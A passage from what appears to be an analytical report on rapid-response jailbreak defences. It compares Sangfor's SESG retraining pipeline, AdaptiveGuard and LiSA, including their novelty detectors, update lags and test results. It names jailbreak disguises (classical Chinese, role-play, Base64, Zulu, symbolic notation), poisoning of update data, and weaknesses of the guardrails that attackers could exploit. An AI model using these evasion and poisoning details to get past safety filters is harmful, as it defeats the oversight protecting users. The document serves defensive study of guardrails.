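It is unclear from this case how long the retraining took. The new classifier was ready within 18 days of the order, but during that time Anthropic was also reviewing the evidence with the government and negotiating the model's return. The suspension ended the public's exposure no more than three days after the model's release, but it also stopped all legitimate use for almost three weeks. Anthropic might have avoided the suspension if it could have retrained and released a filter within a day and officials had been willing to wait that long.

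### Failures mild enough to bear

Rapid response always lets some attacks through before it begins, so it suits cases where the first few do little harm. This is the condition that developers can do least about. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate on its own where a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. It works better where an attacker needs a long series of answers, or where people tend to try a jailbreak on something trivial, such as making a model swear, before using it for something dangerous.

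Anthropic's case for relying on rapid response against biological weapons depends on the first of these. The company expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works for a few days would give only limited help, particularly since many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less.

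This argument is reasonable but has two weak points. An attacker might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, and Anthropic says it has no confident view on how likely that is. The argument also requires repairs to take much less time than the project they interrupt. A fix within 10 days meets that requirement comfortably, but without published repair times, outsiders can't tell whether fixes that took longer than hoped were still quick enough.

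Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the Fable 5 failure was mild. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By this account, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The government considered the report serious enough to restrict the model. CNAS, writing while talks continued, described the severity as unresolved and recommended a permanent official process for assessing jailbreaks.

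Anthropic and several partner companies have since drafted a severity scale that rates each cybersecurity jailbreak from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of the other factors, so a rating can fall as the same abilities become widely available. Assessors may raise the resulting rating but never lower it. One reason for raising it is that no fix is possible in the near term, so a failure can count as more severe when its update lag is likely to be long.

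Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. The severity scale is a draft and its scores depend on judgement, so it might not have settled the dispute in June.

AI agents make the condition harder to meet. Peng and colleagues tested conversations, where a harmful answer usually does damage only after a person acts on it, but an agent can do the damage itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained wide administrator access in under 13 hours. Anthropic's 2025 process could have trained and evaluated a new filter in that time, but a deployment that took days would have come too late.

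## Sangfor's guardrail, retrained within a day of each new threat

Anthropic could train and evaluate a new filter in a few hours, but it published no repair times for its live filters. Sangfor, the largest seller of cybersecurity hardware in China in 2024, has published how long each stage of an update takes for the guardrail that protects its customers' AI systems. Until spring 2026, the company updated the guardrail mostly by hand. Its security team found a new threat, analysts assessed it, annotators labelled fresh examples, and engineers retrained and redeployed the model. Ming and colleagues report that each threat took 40 to 90 hours, so the team could handle at most three or four a month.

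Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated its guardrail mainly through SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), a group of AI agents that prepare the training data, retrain the guardrail and test it. A new version takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The guardrail is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. It labels each conversation harmful or harmless and gives a category and a reason.

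### Noticing a threat

Some of the threats that got past Sangfor's guardrail were familiar requests that people had rewritten in classical Chinese, framed as role-play or encoded as systems of equations. Others were plainly worded but concerned subjects the guardrail had never been trained to block. For example, one message told readers to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas.

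The security team learns of new disguises from customers, its own attack exercises, research papers and security forums. Requests about new subjects are harder to spot because their wording doesn't look like an attack. Customers report most of these. A bank, for example, might notice that the guardrail lets through requests for help with gambling.

SESG also looks for subjects that nobody has reported. It converts each conversation into an embedding, finds the 10 most similar samples in the training data and calculates a novelty score:

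Novelty score = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the 10 nearest training samples

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and it falls as the texts diverge in meaning. A conversation's score is 1 minus its average similarity to its nearest samples, so an average of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1. To set the threshold, SESG scores every training sample against the rest and takes the 99th percentile of those scores. It recalculates the threshold after each update, so a subject the guardrail has learned no longer counts as new.

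Even if all traffic resembled the training data, about 1% of conversations, or 10,000 in a million, would exceed this threshold. SESG therefore groups similar conversations and alerts the security team only when a group reaches 30 conversations. The team then decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

Grouping saves staff time but delays detection of rare threats. A subject that comes up in five conversations a day would take six days to reach 30, nine times as long as the fastest update. Ming and colleagues don't report how many threats the score has found, so its practical value is unclear.

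### From 30 examples to a new version

Once the team confirms a failure, it writes a description that separates harmful cases from harmless ones and supplies at least 30 examples. Three agents then take over:

1. The first agent writes about 4,000 samples, half of them harmful. For a new disguise, it works out the rewriting rules and applies them to plain requests from a store of more than 100,000 that Sangfor has already labelled. For a new subject, it imitates the examples. It draws on three language models, partly because any one of them would refuse too many of these writing tasks.
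2. The second agent checks each label against the team's description and returns faulty samples for repair. It then runs every sample past the deployed guardrail eight times. A sample counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once, or if its average confidence is 80% or lower. The agent keeps all the hard samples and some of the easy ones.
3. The third agent trains a new version from the base model on the data kept from every round so far. It tests the result and decides what happens next.

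The harmless samples matter as much as the harmful ones. If they were all about unrelated subjects, the guardrail could score well by blocking any mention of gambling or money. For a new subject, SESG therefore requires every harmless sample to be a near miss. One harmful gambling sample, for example, is a question about which betting system for the dice game Sic Bo is more scientific, and its harmless counterpart is a question about how banks can use data analysis to prevent illegal flows of money. For a new disguise, only 20% to 30% of the harmless samples need to be near misses, because the guardrail mainly has to learn that the disguise, such as classical Chinese, isn't harmful in itself.

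The release rule depends on F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Test result | Next step |
|---|---|
| At least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Release |
| Below 90 on the new threat | Generate new data, or hand the threat to a person after a second failure |
| Anything else | Correct the new version with reinforcement learning and test it again |

The 5-point limit applies to the change from the version in service, so small losses could add up. The score for an old threat could fall 4 points in each of five rounds, 20 in total, without blocking a release. This hasn't happened so far. The score for classical Chinese, the first threat, fell by only 0.4 points over the next five rounds.

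### Where the 16 hours go

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Confirming the failure and preparing the examples | about 2 hours |
| Generating samples | about 5 hours |
| Checking and selecting them | about 3 hours |
| Training on eight H100 chips | about 6 hours |
| Reinforcement learning, if needed | about 8 hours more |

Ming and colleagues describe six rounds in detail. Two, for classical Chinese and role-play, needed the extra stage and took about 24 hours.

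The 16 hours start when someone begins to confirm the failure. By then the guardrail had already let the threat through on live traffic, for a period that Ming and colleagues don't report. The 16 hours also exclude the release review after training, so they are a lower bound on the update lag. Ming and colleagues don't mention a temporary block during retraining, such as Cisco's signatures.

It is also unclear whether the manual process took 40 to 90 hours of elapsed time or of working time. A chart plots the hours as elapsed time, but Ming and colleagues write elsewhere that each threat took from a few days to a couple of weeks. If they are working hours, they would fill one to two weeks of eight-hour days, and automation would save more calendar time than the figures suggest.

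Between April and June, 15 new threats needed an update, and SESG closed 14 of them in two months. The manual process could have closed six to eight. At 16 to 24 hours each, 14 updates take 9 to 14 days in total, so the system must have been idle most of the time. Ming and colleagues report that the pace now depends on how quickly threats surface and pass release review. Faster training would therefore close few additional threats, but it would still shorten customers' exposure to each one.

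### Results over six rounds

Every round brought the guardrail above the required score for the threat that prompted it. The table gives F1 scores on test sets from Sangfor's production traffic:

| Threat | March version | After its own update | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| False claims about territory | 21.56 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
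| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 84.13 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| Mathematical notation | 57.95 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

The guardrail also kept its general ability. From the March version to the sixth update, its scores rose on five public benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on another. The score on that benchmark had dropped by 4 points after the gambling update before recovering.

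Retraining the guardrail on one threat did little to prepare it for the next. Three updates on other threats raised its gambling score only from 52 to 60. After five updates, its score on mathematical notation was still below 69. The guardrail therefore lags behind each new threat, however many it has already been trained on.

The near-perfect scores probably overstate coverage. Sangfor built the test sets largely from cases its guardrail had mishandled, which lowers the starting scores, and it drew them from the same customers' traffic as the training examples. A better guide comes from three further sets, which the researchers took from published jailbreak methods and kept out of training. The final version scored between 92.36 and 97.08 on them. But these sets contain only harmful requests, so the guardrail can't lose points for false refusals, and F1 makes the results look better than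 they are. The share of attacks missed can be worked out from the scores:

| Published attack | Missed by the March version | Missed after six updates | Share of the earlier misses now caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 40% | 11% | 72% |
| Role-play | 30% | 6% | 81% |
| Symbolic logic | 44% | 14% | 68% |

In the cost model's terms, the updates had about 70% to 80% coverage of attacks that came from outside Sangfor's own traffic.

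Some of Sangfor's test sets are also small. The one for dangerous safety advice has 184 cases, so a score of 99.22 means two mistakes. Only 56 of those cases are harmless, and a guardrail that wrongly refuses about 5% of harmless requests could still get all 56 right.

Sangfor employees helped write the paper, so the company was evaluating its own product. However, Ming and colleagues released all nine test sets. They also repeated the six rounds with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and got similar gains, so the results don't depend on one model. The guardrail still needs a test by outsiders with attacks Sangfor has never seen. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that a guardrail's accuracy can fall sharply on new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, one of the guardrails that Ming and colleagues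 used for comparison, classified 91% of published prompts correctly but only 34% of the prompts written for the study. Though there were only 145 new prompts, the gap is far too large to be chance.

On all six threats, Sangfor's final version outscored every other guardrail in the comparison, including AdaptiveGuard, which also updates itself. The fixed guardrails were at a disadvantage because nobody had trained them on these threats, and they may also follow different rules. Sangfor's ten categories of harm reflect the content laws where its customers operate, and they include subversion of state power and damage to the country's reputation. Another company's guardrail that allows a false claim about Chinese territory may be working as intended. The scores measure agreement with Sangfor's rules, and fast updates can extend political censorship as easily as they can block dangerous advice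 about gas leaks.

### A guardrail that errs in one direction

A guardrail's mistakes on an unfamiliar threat tend to be of one kind. The March version caught only 42.58% of harmful gambling requests, so most of the hard samples were harmful. If the next version were trained on the hard samples alone, it would learn mainly that gambling requests are harmful and would block too many legitimate ones.

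SESG corrects for this when it adds easy samples. For whichever class the guardrail handles badly, harmful or harmless, it adds easy samples equal to 25% of the hard ones. For the other class, it adds 50%. For instance, with 1,000 hard harmful samples and 400 hard harmless ones, it would add 250 easy harmful samples and 200 easy harmless ones.

Ming and colleagues compared this with other ways of selecting the gambling data. Converted into numbers of cases, their results were:

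| Training samples | Number | Harmful requests missed (of 357) | Harmless requests blocked (of 399) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (March version) | – | 205 | 71 |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 36 | 35 |
| Hard, plus easy ones at a higher rate on the harmful side | 2,980 | 12 | 32 |
| Hard, plus easy ones at a higher rate on the harmless side | 2,740 | 4 | 6 |
| All | 4,000 | 11 | 8 |

SESG's choice, in the fourth row, raised the share of harmful requests caught to 98.88%. Reversing the two rates caught almost as many but blocked five times as many harmless requests. The advantage over using all 4,000 samples is less certain, because it amounts to nine fewer mistakes, with one reported result for each method, and the two tied on role-play. The clearer benefit is a smaller training set, which saves time in every later round because SESG reuses that data.

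On role-play, the March version made the opposite error. It caught 97% of harmful requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones, such as a request to play a Roman fire chief directing an evacuation. The update cut the share of harmless requests blocked to under 2% and caught almost the same share of harmful ones. Until then, customers had a guardrail that refused too much, which an F1 score of 84 did not reveal.

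### Starting again from the base model

SESG retrains the guardrail from the base model each time, so the guardrail learns old and new threats together. This guards against catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something new. The paper's overview describes training as starting from the deployed version, but its detailed account and its discussion of the results both describe starting again from the base model.

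In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two chat models on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another. Both models ended up complying with more harmful requests than before, and the size of the increase depended largely on which task came last. Mixing 500 safety examples into each stage prevented this decline in safety but could also increase refusals of harmless requests. When Mistral-7B was trained directly on the example answers, its compliance with harmful requests fell by an average of 51 percentage points from its original level, while its refusals of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones rose by 53.

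The experiment used chat models learning unrelated tasks, so its numbers don't apply to a guardrail. But it does show that repeating old safety data can preserve protection while making a model much less useful. Harmful prompts made up 70% of the study's safety examples. Sangfor starts each round with equal numbers of harmful and harmless samples and makes many of the harmless ones closely resemble harmful ones, which may be why its guardrail has avoided a similar rise in refusals.

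Starting fresh each round also makes mistakes easier to reverse. Engineers can restore the previous version and leave the bad round's data out of the next version. If each version built on the last, an error discovered three rounds later would already have influenced every version since.

The guardrail is small enough to make retraining from scratch practical every time. The amount of training should grow slowly, because each round adds only 2,000 to 2,800 samples, just over 1% of the roughly 200,000 records Sangfor used to train the March version.

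### Why a person still confirms each failure

SESG could run without human confirmation, but Ming and colleagues keep that step to make the system harder to poison. SESG expands 30 examples into 4,000 samples, so each example shapes about 130 of them. Skipping confirmation would save at most two hours, and anyone who could slip in a few examples would have considerable influence over the next version.

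Confirming an example has to involve more than checking that it is a real attack. Huang and colleagues needed only 18 corrupted examples for their attack on rapid response, and those examples still worked as jailbreaks, so a reviewer who checked only that would have accepted them. A language model that screened for tampering did better but missed about 10%. In one test, generating the samples with a model trained to ignore planted instructions stopped the attack completely, but the researchers expect more adaptive attacks to get past such models.

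Ming and colleagues did not test SESG against poisoning. Its method for new disguises probably offers some protection, because the examples supply only the rewriting style, while the requests and labels come from Sangfor's own store. For new subjects, the agent imitates the examples directly, so more depends on the person who approves them.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments in which corrupted fine-tuning data taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a hidden trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of corrupted samples rather than their share of the total. Sangfor's 200,000 older records may therefore do little to dilute a bad batch. Because SESG reuses its data, the batch would also affect every later version until someone removed it. Retraining from the base model makes removal effective, but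 someone must first notice the bad data.

### Languages and longer conversations

The one threat SESG failed to stop was an attack in a language with little training data. Two rounds of updates fell short, and the security team took over. Ming and colleagues blame the language models that write the training samples, which are weak in such languages. The quality of these samples limits the update, so adding chips or shortening the training run would not help. Attackers could exploit this weakness by choosing such a language.

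SESG also handles only single requests and single exchanges between a user and a model, which Ming and colleagues say make up nearly all of Sangfor's customer traffic. But some jailbreaks build up to a harmful request over several messages, each of which may look harmless. A guardrail for AI agents faces a harder version of this problem, because it has to judge a long series of actions and their combined effect. Generating and checking 4,000 realistic records of such series would probably take much longer than the eight hours SESG needs for short texts.

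## AdaptiveGuard, a filter that updates itself when an input looks unfamiliar

Sangfor updates its guardrail only after a person has confirmed a failure. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that changes its own weights, without human confirmation, whenever a prompt looks unlike its training data. The researchers developed it with Transurban, a toll road company that had replaced its menu-based customer service assistant with one built on a language model. The new assistant could answer far more questions, including how to drive through a toll point without paying. The researchers tested the guardrail in simulations, not on Transurban's live traffic.

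They had found that Llama Guard, a widely used fixed guardrail, blocked 72 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 12 when the same prompts were disguised in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

AdaptiveGuard is a version of GPT-2, an old and very small language model with 137 million parameters. Yang and colleagues trained it on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts in plain language. It converts each new prompt into an embedding and measures its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one.

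Ordinary distance would be misleading, because some numbers in an embedding vary widely among normal prompts and others hardly at all. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the new prompt's embedding, μ is the average for one class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. With only two numbers that vary independently, the formula becomes:

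d(x) = √[((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((x₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)²]

Each σ is a standard deviation, the typical spread of that number. Suppose safe prompts centre on (0, 0) and unsafe ones on (12, 0), with a spread of 3 in the first number and 1 in the second:

| New prompt | Distance from safe | Distance from unsafe | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| (0, 4) | 4.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |

AdaptiveGuard flags a prompt if the smaller distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the distances among its training prompts. In this example the threshold would be about 3 if the data were normally distributed, so only the second prompt counts as unfamiliar. The first is equally close to both classes, and the guardrail could easily misclassify it, but it would not trigger an update.

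### A small update for each flagged prompt

When AdaptiveGuard flags a prompt as unfamiliar, it updates itself with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large table of weights, W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two smaller tables, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA and training changes only B and A. For a 768 by 768 table, a size found in GPT-2, AdaptiveGuard's settings make B 768 by 32 and A 32 by 768. Training then adjusts 49,152 numbers instead of 589,824, about 8% as many.

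Yang and colleagues chose LoRA partly to limit catastrophic forgetting. A guardrail uses the same weights for old and new threats, and training only on a new attack adjusts them to reduce errors on that attack without accounting for errors this causes on other inputs. Sangfor addresses this by retraining on all its old data. LoRA needs no old data, but it only restricts the size and form of the change, so some forgetting is still possible.

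### Learning an attack in seconds

To test the detector, the researchers disguised 1,050 harmful prompts with ten jailbreak methods, including role-play templates, ciphers and translation into Zulu. They mixed these with 954 plainly worded prompts, 640 of them harmful. The detector flagged 95.5% of the disguised prompts, and 96.8% of its flags were correct.

The attacks were less unfamiliar than this suggests, because the researchers had trained the model to distinguish 17,176 known jailbreaks from normal inputs. They had also limited the normal training prompts to 100 characters, like typical customer questions, so the model may have detected some jailbreaks by their length.

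The figures also imply about 33 false flags, or 3.5% of the plain prompts. On a service that receives 100,000 ordinary messages and 100 new attacks a day, the detector would flag about 96 attacks and 3,500 ordinary messages. Ordinary messages would then trigger about 97% of its updates.

For each attack, Yang and colleagues then fed AdaptiveGuard flagged prompts one at a time and tested it on 50 others with the same disguise. It reached its best result after 2 to 38 updates, with a median of 2, while Llama Guard, updated the same way, needed a median of 4. Each AdaptiveGuard update took 0.6 seconds, so even 38 updates took only about 23 seconds of training, compared with about six hours for a new version of Sangfor's guardrail. In the end, AdaptiveGuard caught at least 90% of the prompts for every attack and 99% on average. However, the researchers did not test altered versions of each disguise,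 on which the filters in Peng and colleagues' benchmark did noticeably worse.

### What the updates did to ordinary prompts

AdaptiveGuard's F1 on the 954 plain prompts stayed within 0.4 points during the updates and ended at a median of 85%. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, F1 ended at 80%.

This difference may matter more than it seems. F1 is usually calculated with harmful prompts as the cases to catch. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they did this, but if they did, a guardrail that blocked all 954 prompts would score 80.3%. Full fine-tuning scored between 80.0% and 80.1% after every attack, so the guardrail had probably lost almost all its ability to recognise harmless prompts. LoRA seems to have prevented this. But Yang and colleagues don't report false refusals separately, so a score of 85% could mean that the guardrail missed a quarter of the harmful prompts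 and blocked no harmless ones, or that it caught every harmful prompt and blocked 71% of the harmless ones.

AdaptiveGuard risks overblocking because the data used to update it consisted entirely of attacks. A guardrail could score perfectly on the Zulu attack by blocking everything written in Zulu, and the test contained no harmless Zulu prompts that would have revealed this. In the published design, no step checks whether a flagged prompt is harmful before the update. A customer's question in Zulu about a toll invoice might therefore teach the guardrail to block the next such question.

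Other detectors also mistake unfamiliar harmless inputs for attacks. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) examines JailDAM, a detector that learns only from harmless examples and protects models that handle images and text. In its original test, 95% of its flags were correct. When the researchers added unfamiliar harmless material, such as questions about medical images, only 57% were correct. A modified version also learned from attacks and compared how much each input differed from the harmless examples and from the attacks. In a harder test, it caught 93% of attacks, up from 71%, but it still flagged 24% of harmless inputs, far too many for its flags to trigger updates without a person checking them.

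### Forgetting over a series of updates

In most of their tests, Yang and colleagues reset AdaptiveGuard before each new attack. They also ran one version through all ten attacks in a row, and it caught every test prompt for each. They conclude that it remembers earlier attacks, but they tested each attack just after the guardrail had learned it and did not retest the first attack after the tenth. The experiment shows that the guardrail could keep learning new attacks, but not whether it remembered earlier ones.

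Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, found that forgetting does affect guardrails. They fine-tuned three guardrails of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five areas of harm, one after another, and the guardrails became worse at identifying which kind of harm a conversation contained. They got better results by training a small separate model for each area and freezing it before adding the next. A router, another small model, sends each conversation to the relevant models. Developers have to retrain the router on a sample of data from every area whenever they add one, so they still need to keep some old data.

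Retraining on all the data is still hard to beat. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025), a benchmark of methods for learning in stages, a model trained on all old and new data together forgot less than 5%. Every method that avoided full retraining trailed that model by at least 25%. This supports Sangfor's decision to retrain fully while its model is small, although the benchmark did not involve guardrails. Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and store new lessons as written rules, as Kim and colleagues do.

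### AdaptiveGuard against Sangfor's retraining

Ming and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct contest between the two approaches. They tested AdaptiveGuard on the six threats that Sangfor's guardrail had learned through retraining:

| Threat | Did AdaptiveGuard's detector react? | AdaptiveGuard's final F1 | Sangfor's final F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | Yes | 93.59 | 96.24 |
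| False claims about territory | No | 18.80 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | No | 70.05 | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | Yes | 86.35 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | Yes | 94.49 | 97.87 |
| Mathematical notation | Yes | 92.52 | 97.00 |

AdaptiveGuard's updates were sometimes faster, but its final score was lower on all six threats. On two of them, its detector never reacted, so it never adapted. Its score of 18.80 on territorial claims means it caught at most a fifth of the false ones.

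Where the detector did react, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the training batch that Sangfor's system had produced. The update would normally have excluded the unflagged examples. Since about half of each batch was harmless, a detector that flagged 60% must also have flagged some harmless examples.

The rival system's developers ran this test, so they had an interest in the result. They don't make clear whether AdaptiveGuard ran on Sangfor's model or on the much smaller GPT-2 used in the original paper. A GPT-2 trained on English would have been at a serious disadvantage with Chinese text.

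They did help AdaptiveGuard in one important way, though. For each of the four threats that the detector noticed, they gave AdaptiveGuard the whole batch of samples, including harmless examples, which its own tests had lacked. A person had already confirmed the failure behind each batch, and Sangfor's software had spent hours writing the samples. Even so, AdaptiveGuard trailed by 3 to 12 points, which suggests that small LoRA updates were a less thorough way to learn these threats than full retraining. The large batches may also have hidden some of AdaptiveGuard's speed, since it was designed to learn from a few prompts, not thousands.

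The two lowest scores are evidence about the trigger, not LoRA, because Ming and colleagues did not give AdaptiveGuard the batches for those threats. Nobody knows how well it would have learned them if a person had started the update.

Some results favoured AdaptiveGuard. It missed about 2% of a set of published role-play attacks, while Sangfor's guardrail missed 6%. However, a fixed guardrail about a third the size of Sangfor's also beat Sangfor's on that set. On six general benchmarks, AdaptiveGuard was never much more than 3 points behind, and it led on two, including XSTest, which checks whether a guardrail blocks harmless prompts that sound dangerous. These benchmark results, which come from a rival, are useful evidence that adapting did not ruin AdaptiveGuard's general performance.

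### Threats the trigger can't detect

False claims about territory and bad advice about gas leaks use ordinary sentences, without the odd formatting of a cipher or a role-play template. Ming and colleagues argue that such texts are still unusual in meaning, but a detector can notice this only if its embeddings represent that difference in meaning.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the problem with images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a model to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. A dog scored higher than a familiar image only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Training had never required the model to distinguish cats from dogs, so their embeddings overlapped. Training a guardrail to separate safe from unsafe prompts may likewise never require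 it to represent which country a city belongs to.

Showing a detector examples of unfamiliar data, as Yang and colleagues did with known jailbreaks, doesn't reliably solve this. Li, Lu and colleagues found that the features that best reveal one kind of unfamiliar image often work poorly for another. Jailbreak examples may therefore help a detector detect more jailbreaks without helping it detect a new subject.

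An automatic trigger removes the wait for a person, but the guardrail can then learn only from what the trigger detects. Suppose Sangfor's six threats each lasted a 720-hour month, and AdaptiveGuard learned four of them instantly and the other two never. Its average update lag would be 240 hours. Sangfor takes up to 24 hours once someone starts to confirm a failure, so its average lag would be shorter if people noticed threats within about nine days on average. Half of Sangfor's six threats were new subjects, and a service that instead faced mostly disguised versions of familiar requests would benefit much more from AdaptiveGuard's speed.

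A trigger can also depend on what a prompt does instead of how it looks. Piet and colleagues' second monitor retries a suspected jailbreak on other harmful questions, and it caught even some software-generated strings that look like gibberish. But it would probably miss a false claim about territory too, because such a claim is a plain sentence with no reusable jailbreak to test.

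## LiSA, a guardrail that learns rules from user reports without retraining

LiSA (Lifelong Safety Adaptation) learns from mistakes that users report, whereas AdaptiveGuard reacts to prompts that look unfamiliar. LiSA turns the reports into written rules and stores them in a policy memory, leaving the guardrail's weights unchanged. Kim and colleagues, from Google and Seoul National University, introduced it in May 2026. In their simulations, LiSA closed about four-fifths of the gap between an unadapted guardrail and a perfect score.

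### The case against repeated retraining

Kim and colleagues argue that repeatedly fine-tuning a deployed guardrail is often impractical because users report few mistakes, some reports are wrong, and organisations differ in what they accept. The paper gives no figures for the time or cost of retraining, so the argument depends on how much these three problems matter in practice.

User reports are rare. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), but expressed displeasure in their messages in about 7% of turns. A company that also analyses messages could therefore collect more feedback than one that only counts clicks.

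Scarce reports slow retraining but don't rule it out. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail at Meta that compares each request with stored examples of safe and unsafe ones. New examples take effect within minutes to hours, whereas the paper estimates that retraining takes several days to weeks. Training its 8-billion-parameter guardrail took less than 3.5 hours on one chip, so most of the delay must come from collecting and labelling data and trying out models. Sangfor has since automated much of that work, retraining within a day from 30 examples.

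Differences between organisations are a better argument. Sangfor trains one guardrail for all its customers. A provider whose customers each had their own privacy rules would need either a separately trained guardrail for each customer or one guardrail that uses a different memory for each. The single guardrail is much cheaper to maintain, as the Meta team also points out.

Guardrails that adapt without retraining can be less accurate than trained classifiers. OpenAI's guardrail model, gpt-oss-safeguard, reads a developer's written policy and applies it without further training. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for risks that are changing or for which developers have too few examples to train a classifier. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better.

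### One privacy case, from report to rule

LiSA's privacy cases draw on contextual integrity, a theory that judges information sharing by who shares what with whom, and on what terms. The rules in the following example come from the simulations, but the reports that lead to them are a simplified reconstruction.

1. An agent wants to mention that a man named Ben attended a public lecture. The guardrail refuses, because Ben also has a sensitive secret. A user reports that sharing this was fine.
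2. At the end of the day, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads all the day's reports and writes up to three broad rules without names. One of them allows an agent to mention someone's volunteer work, public advocacy or attendance at an event, provided it doesn't disclose the person's secret.
3. Later, the guardrail lets an agent reveal that Ben went to a meeting of a fringe group with radical beliefs. A user reports that it should have refused. The broad rule doesn't help here, because it treats attendance at any event as harmless.
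4. At the next refresh, software groups similar cases by their embeddings and finds a group with both labels. It fills in a template to make two narrow rules, one for allowing and one for refusing. Both list how the cases differ, for instance that one side involves public lectures and interfaith dialogue and the other involves fringe groups.
5. When a similar case arrives, the software retrieves up to two broad rules, two narrow rules and five past cases. The guardrail considers whether each rule applies, then allows or refuses the action.

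If the software finds neither a narrow rule nor a broad rule with enough support, the guardrail decides as it did before LiSA, so a single report alone does not change its decisions.

The software writes narrow rules only where labels conflict, because only there can they help. The most they can gain is:

Possible gain = share of all cases the broad rule covers × share of those cases with the less common label

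Suppose the rule about events covers 10% of cases, and the guardrail should refuse a fifth of these. Following the broad rule would then cause mistakes in 2% of all cases, and perfect narrow rules would prevent them all. If every covered case had the same label, narrow rules would not help.

One acceptable and one unacceptable case are enough to create a pair of narrow rules, so some of the differences listed in the rules will be coincidences. The rules about Ben also record that Emily "expressed concern" in the acceptable cases, while Sarah "shared her growing fears" in the others. These are nearly the same reason for sharing, so the guardrail has to treat the difference as irrelevant.

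A guardrail may also misapply a good rule. On *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests how well models apply policies included in their prompts, the best model, GPT-5.5, averaged only 54.2%. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 23.6% when given whole policies but 52.4% when given their rules one at a time. LiSA's limit of four rules per decision may therefore help it apply them correctly.

### How much support a rule needs

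LiSA treats a broad rule's accuracy as unknown and estimates it from the number of reports that agree with the rule (s confirmations) and disagree with it (c contradictions). Before any reports, it considers every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely. Afterwards, a Beta distribution describes which values remain plausible, and the rule's confidence is a low quantile of that distribution:

Confidence = low quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

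For example, the 10% quantile is the value that the rule's true accuracy has a 10% chance of falling below. After s confirmations and no contradictions, it equals 0.1 raised to the power 1/(s + 1). One confirmation gives 0.1^(1/2), or about 0.32, and ten give 0.1^(1/11), or about 0.81. Both rules have been right every time, so a score based on past accuracy alone would be 1 for both, even though the second has much more evidence behind it.

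LiSA itself uses the stricter 5% quantile and applies a broad rule only if its confidence is at least 0.55:

| Confirmations | Contradictions | Confidence | Does LiSA use the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 47 | 2 | 0.88 | Yes |

The last row is the rule about attending events, with the counts it had reached in the simulation.

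The mathematical guarantee is weak. Kim and colleagues prove that a rule which passes has an expected error rate of at most 50%. The typical case is much better, since a rule with five confirmations and no contradictions has an expected error rate of about 14%. Both figures assume that the counts are reliable evidence about the rule.

That assumption is doubtful for new rules, because each one starts with counts from all of the day's reports, including those on unrelated subjects. Suppose users send 20 reports in a day, 15 about wrongful refusals and 5 about leaks. Any new rule that allows something starts with 15 confirmations and 5 contradictions, which is just enough to pass. A new rule against the leaks starts with 5 confirmations and 15 contradictions, so it would need roughly 25 more confirmations to pass, however accurate it was. Many minor complaints could therefore delay a rule against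 a serious new failure.

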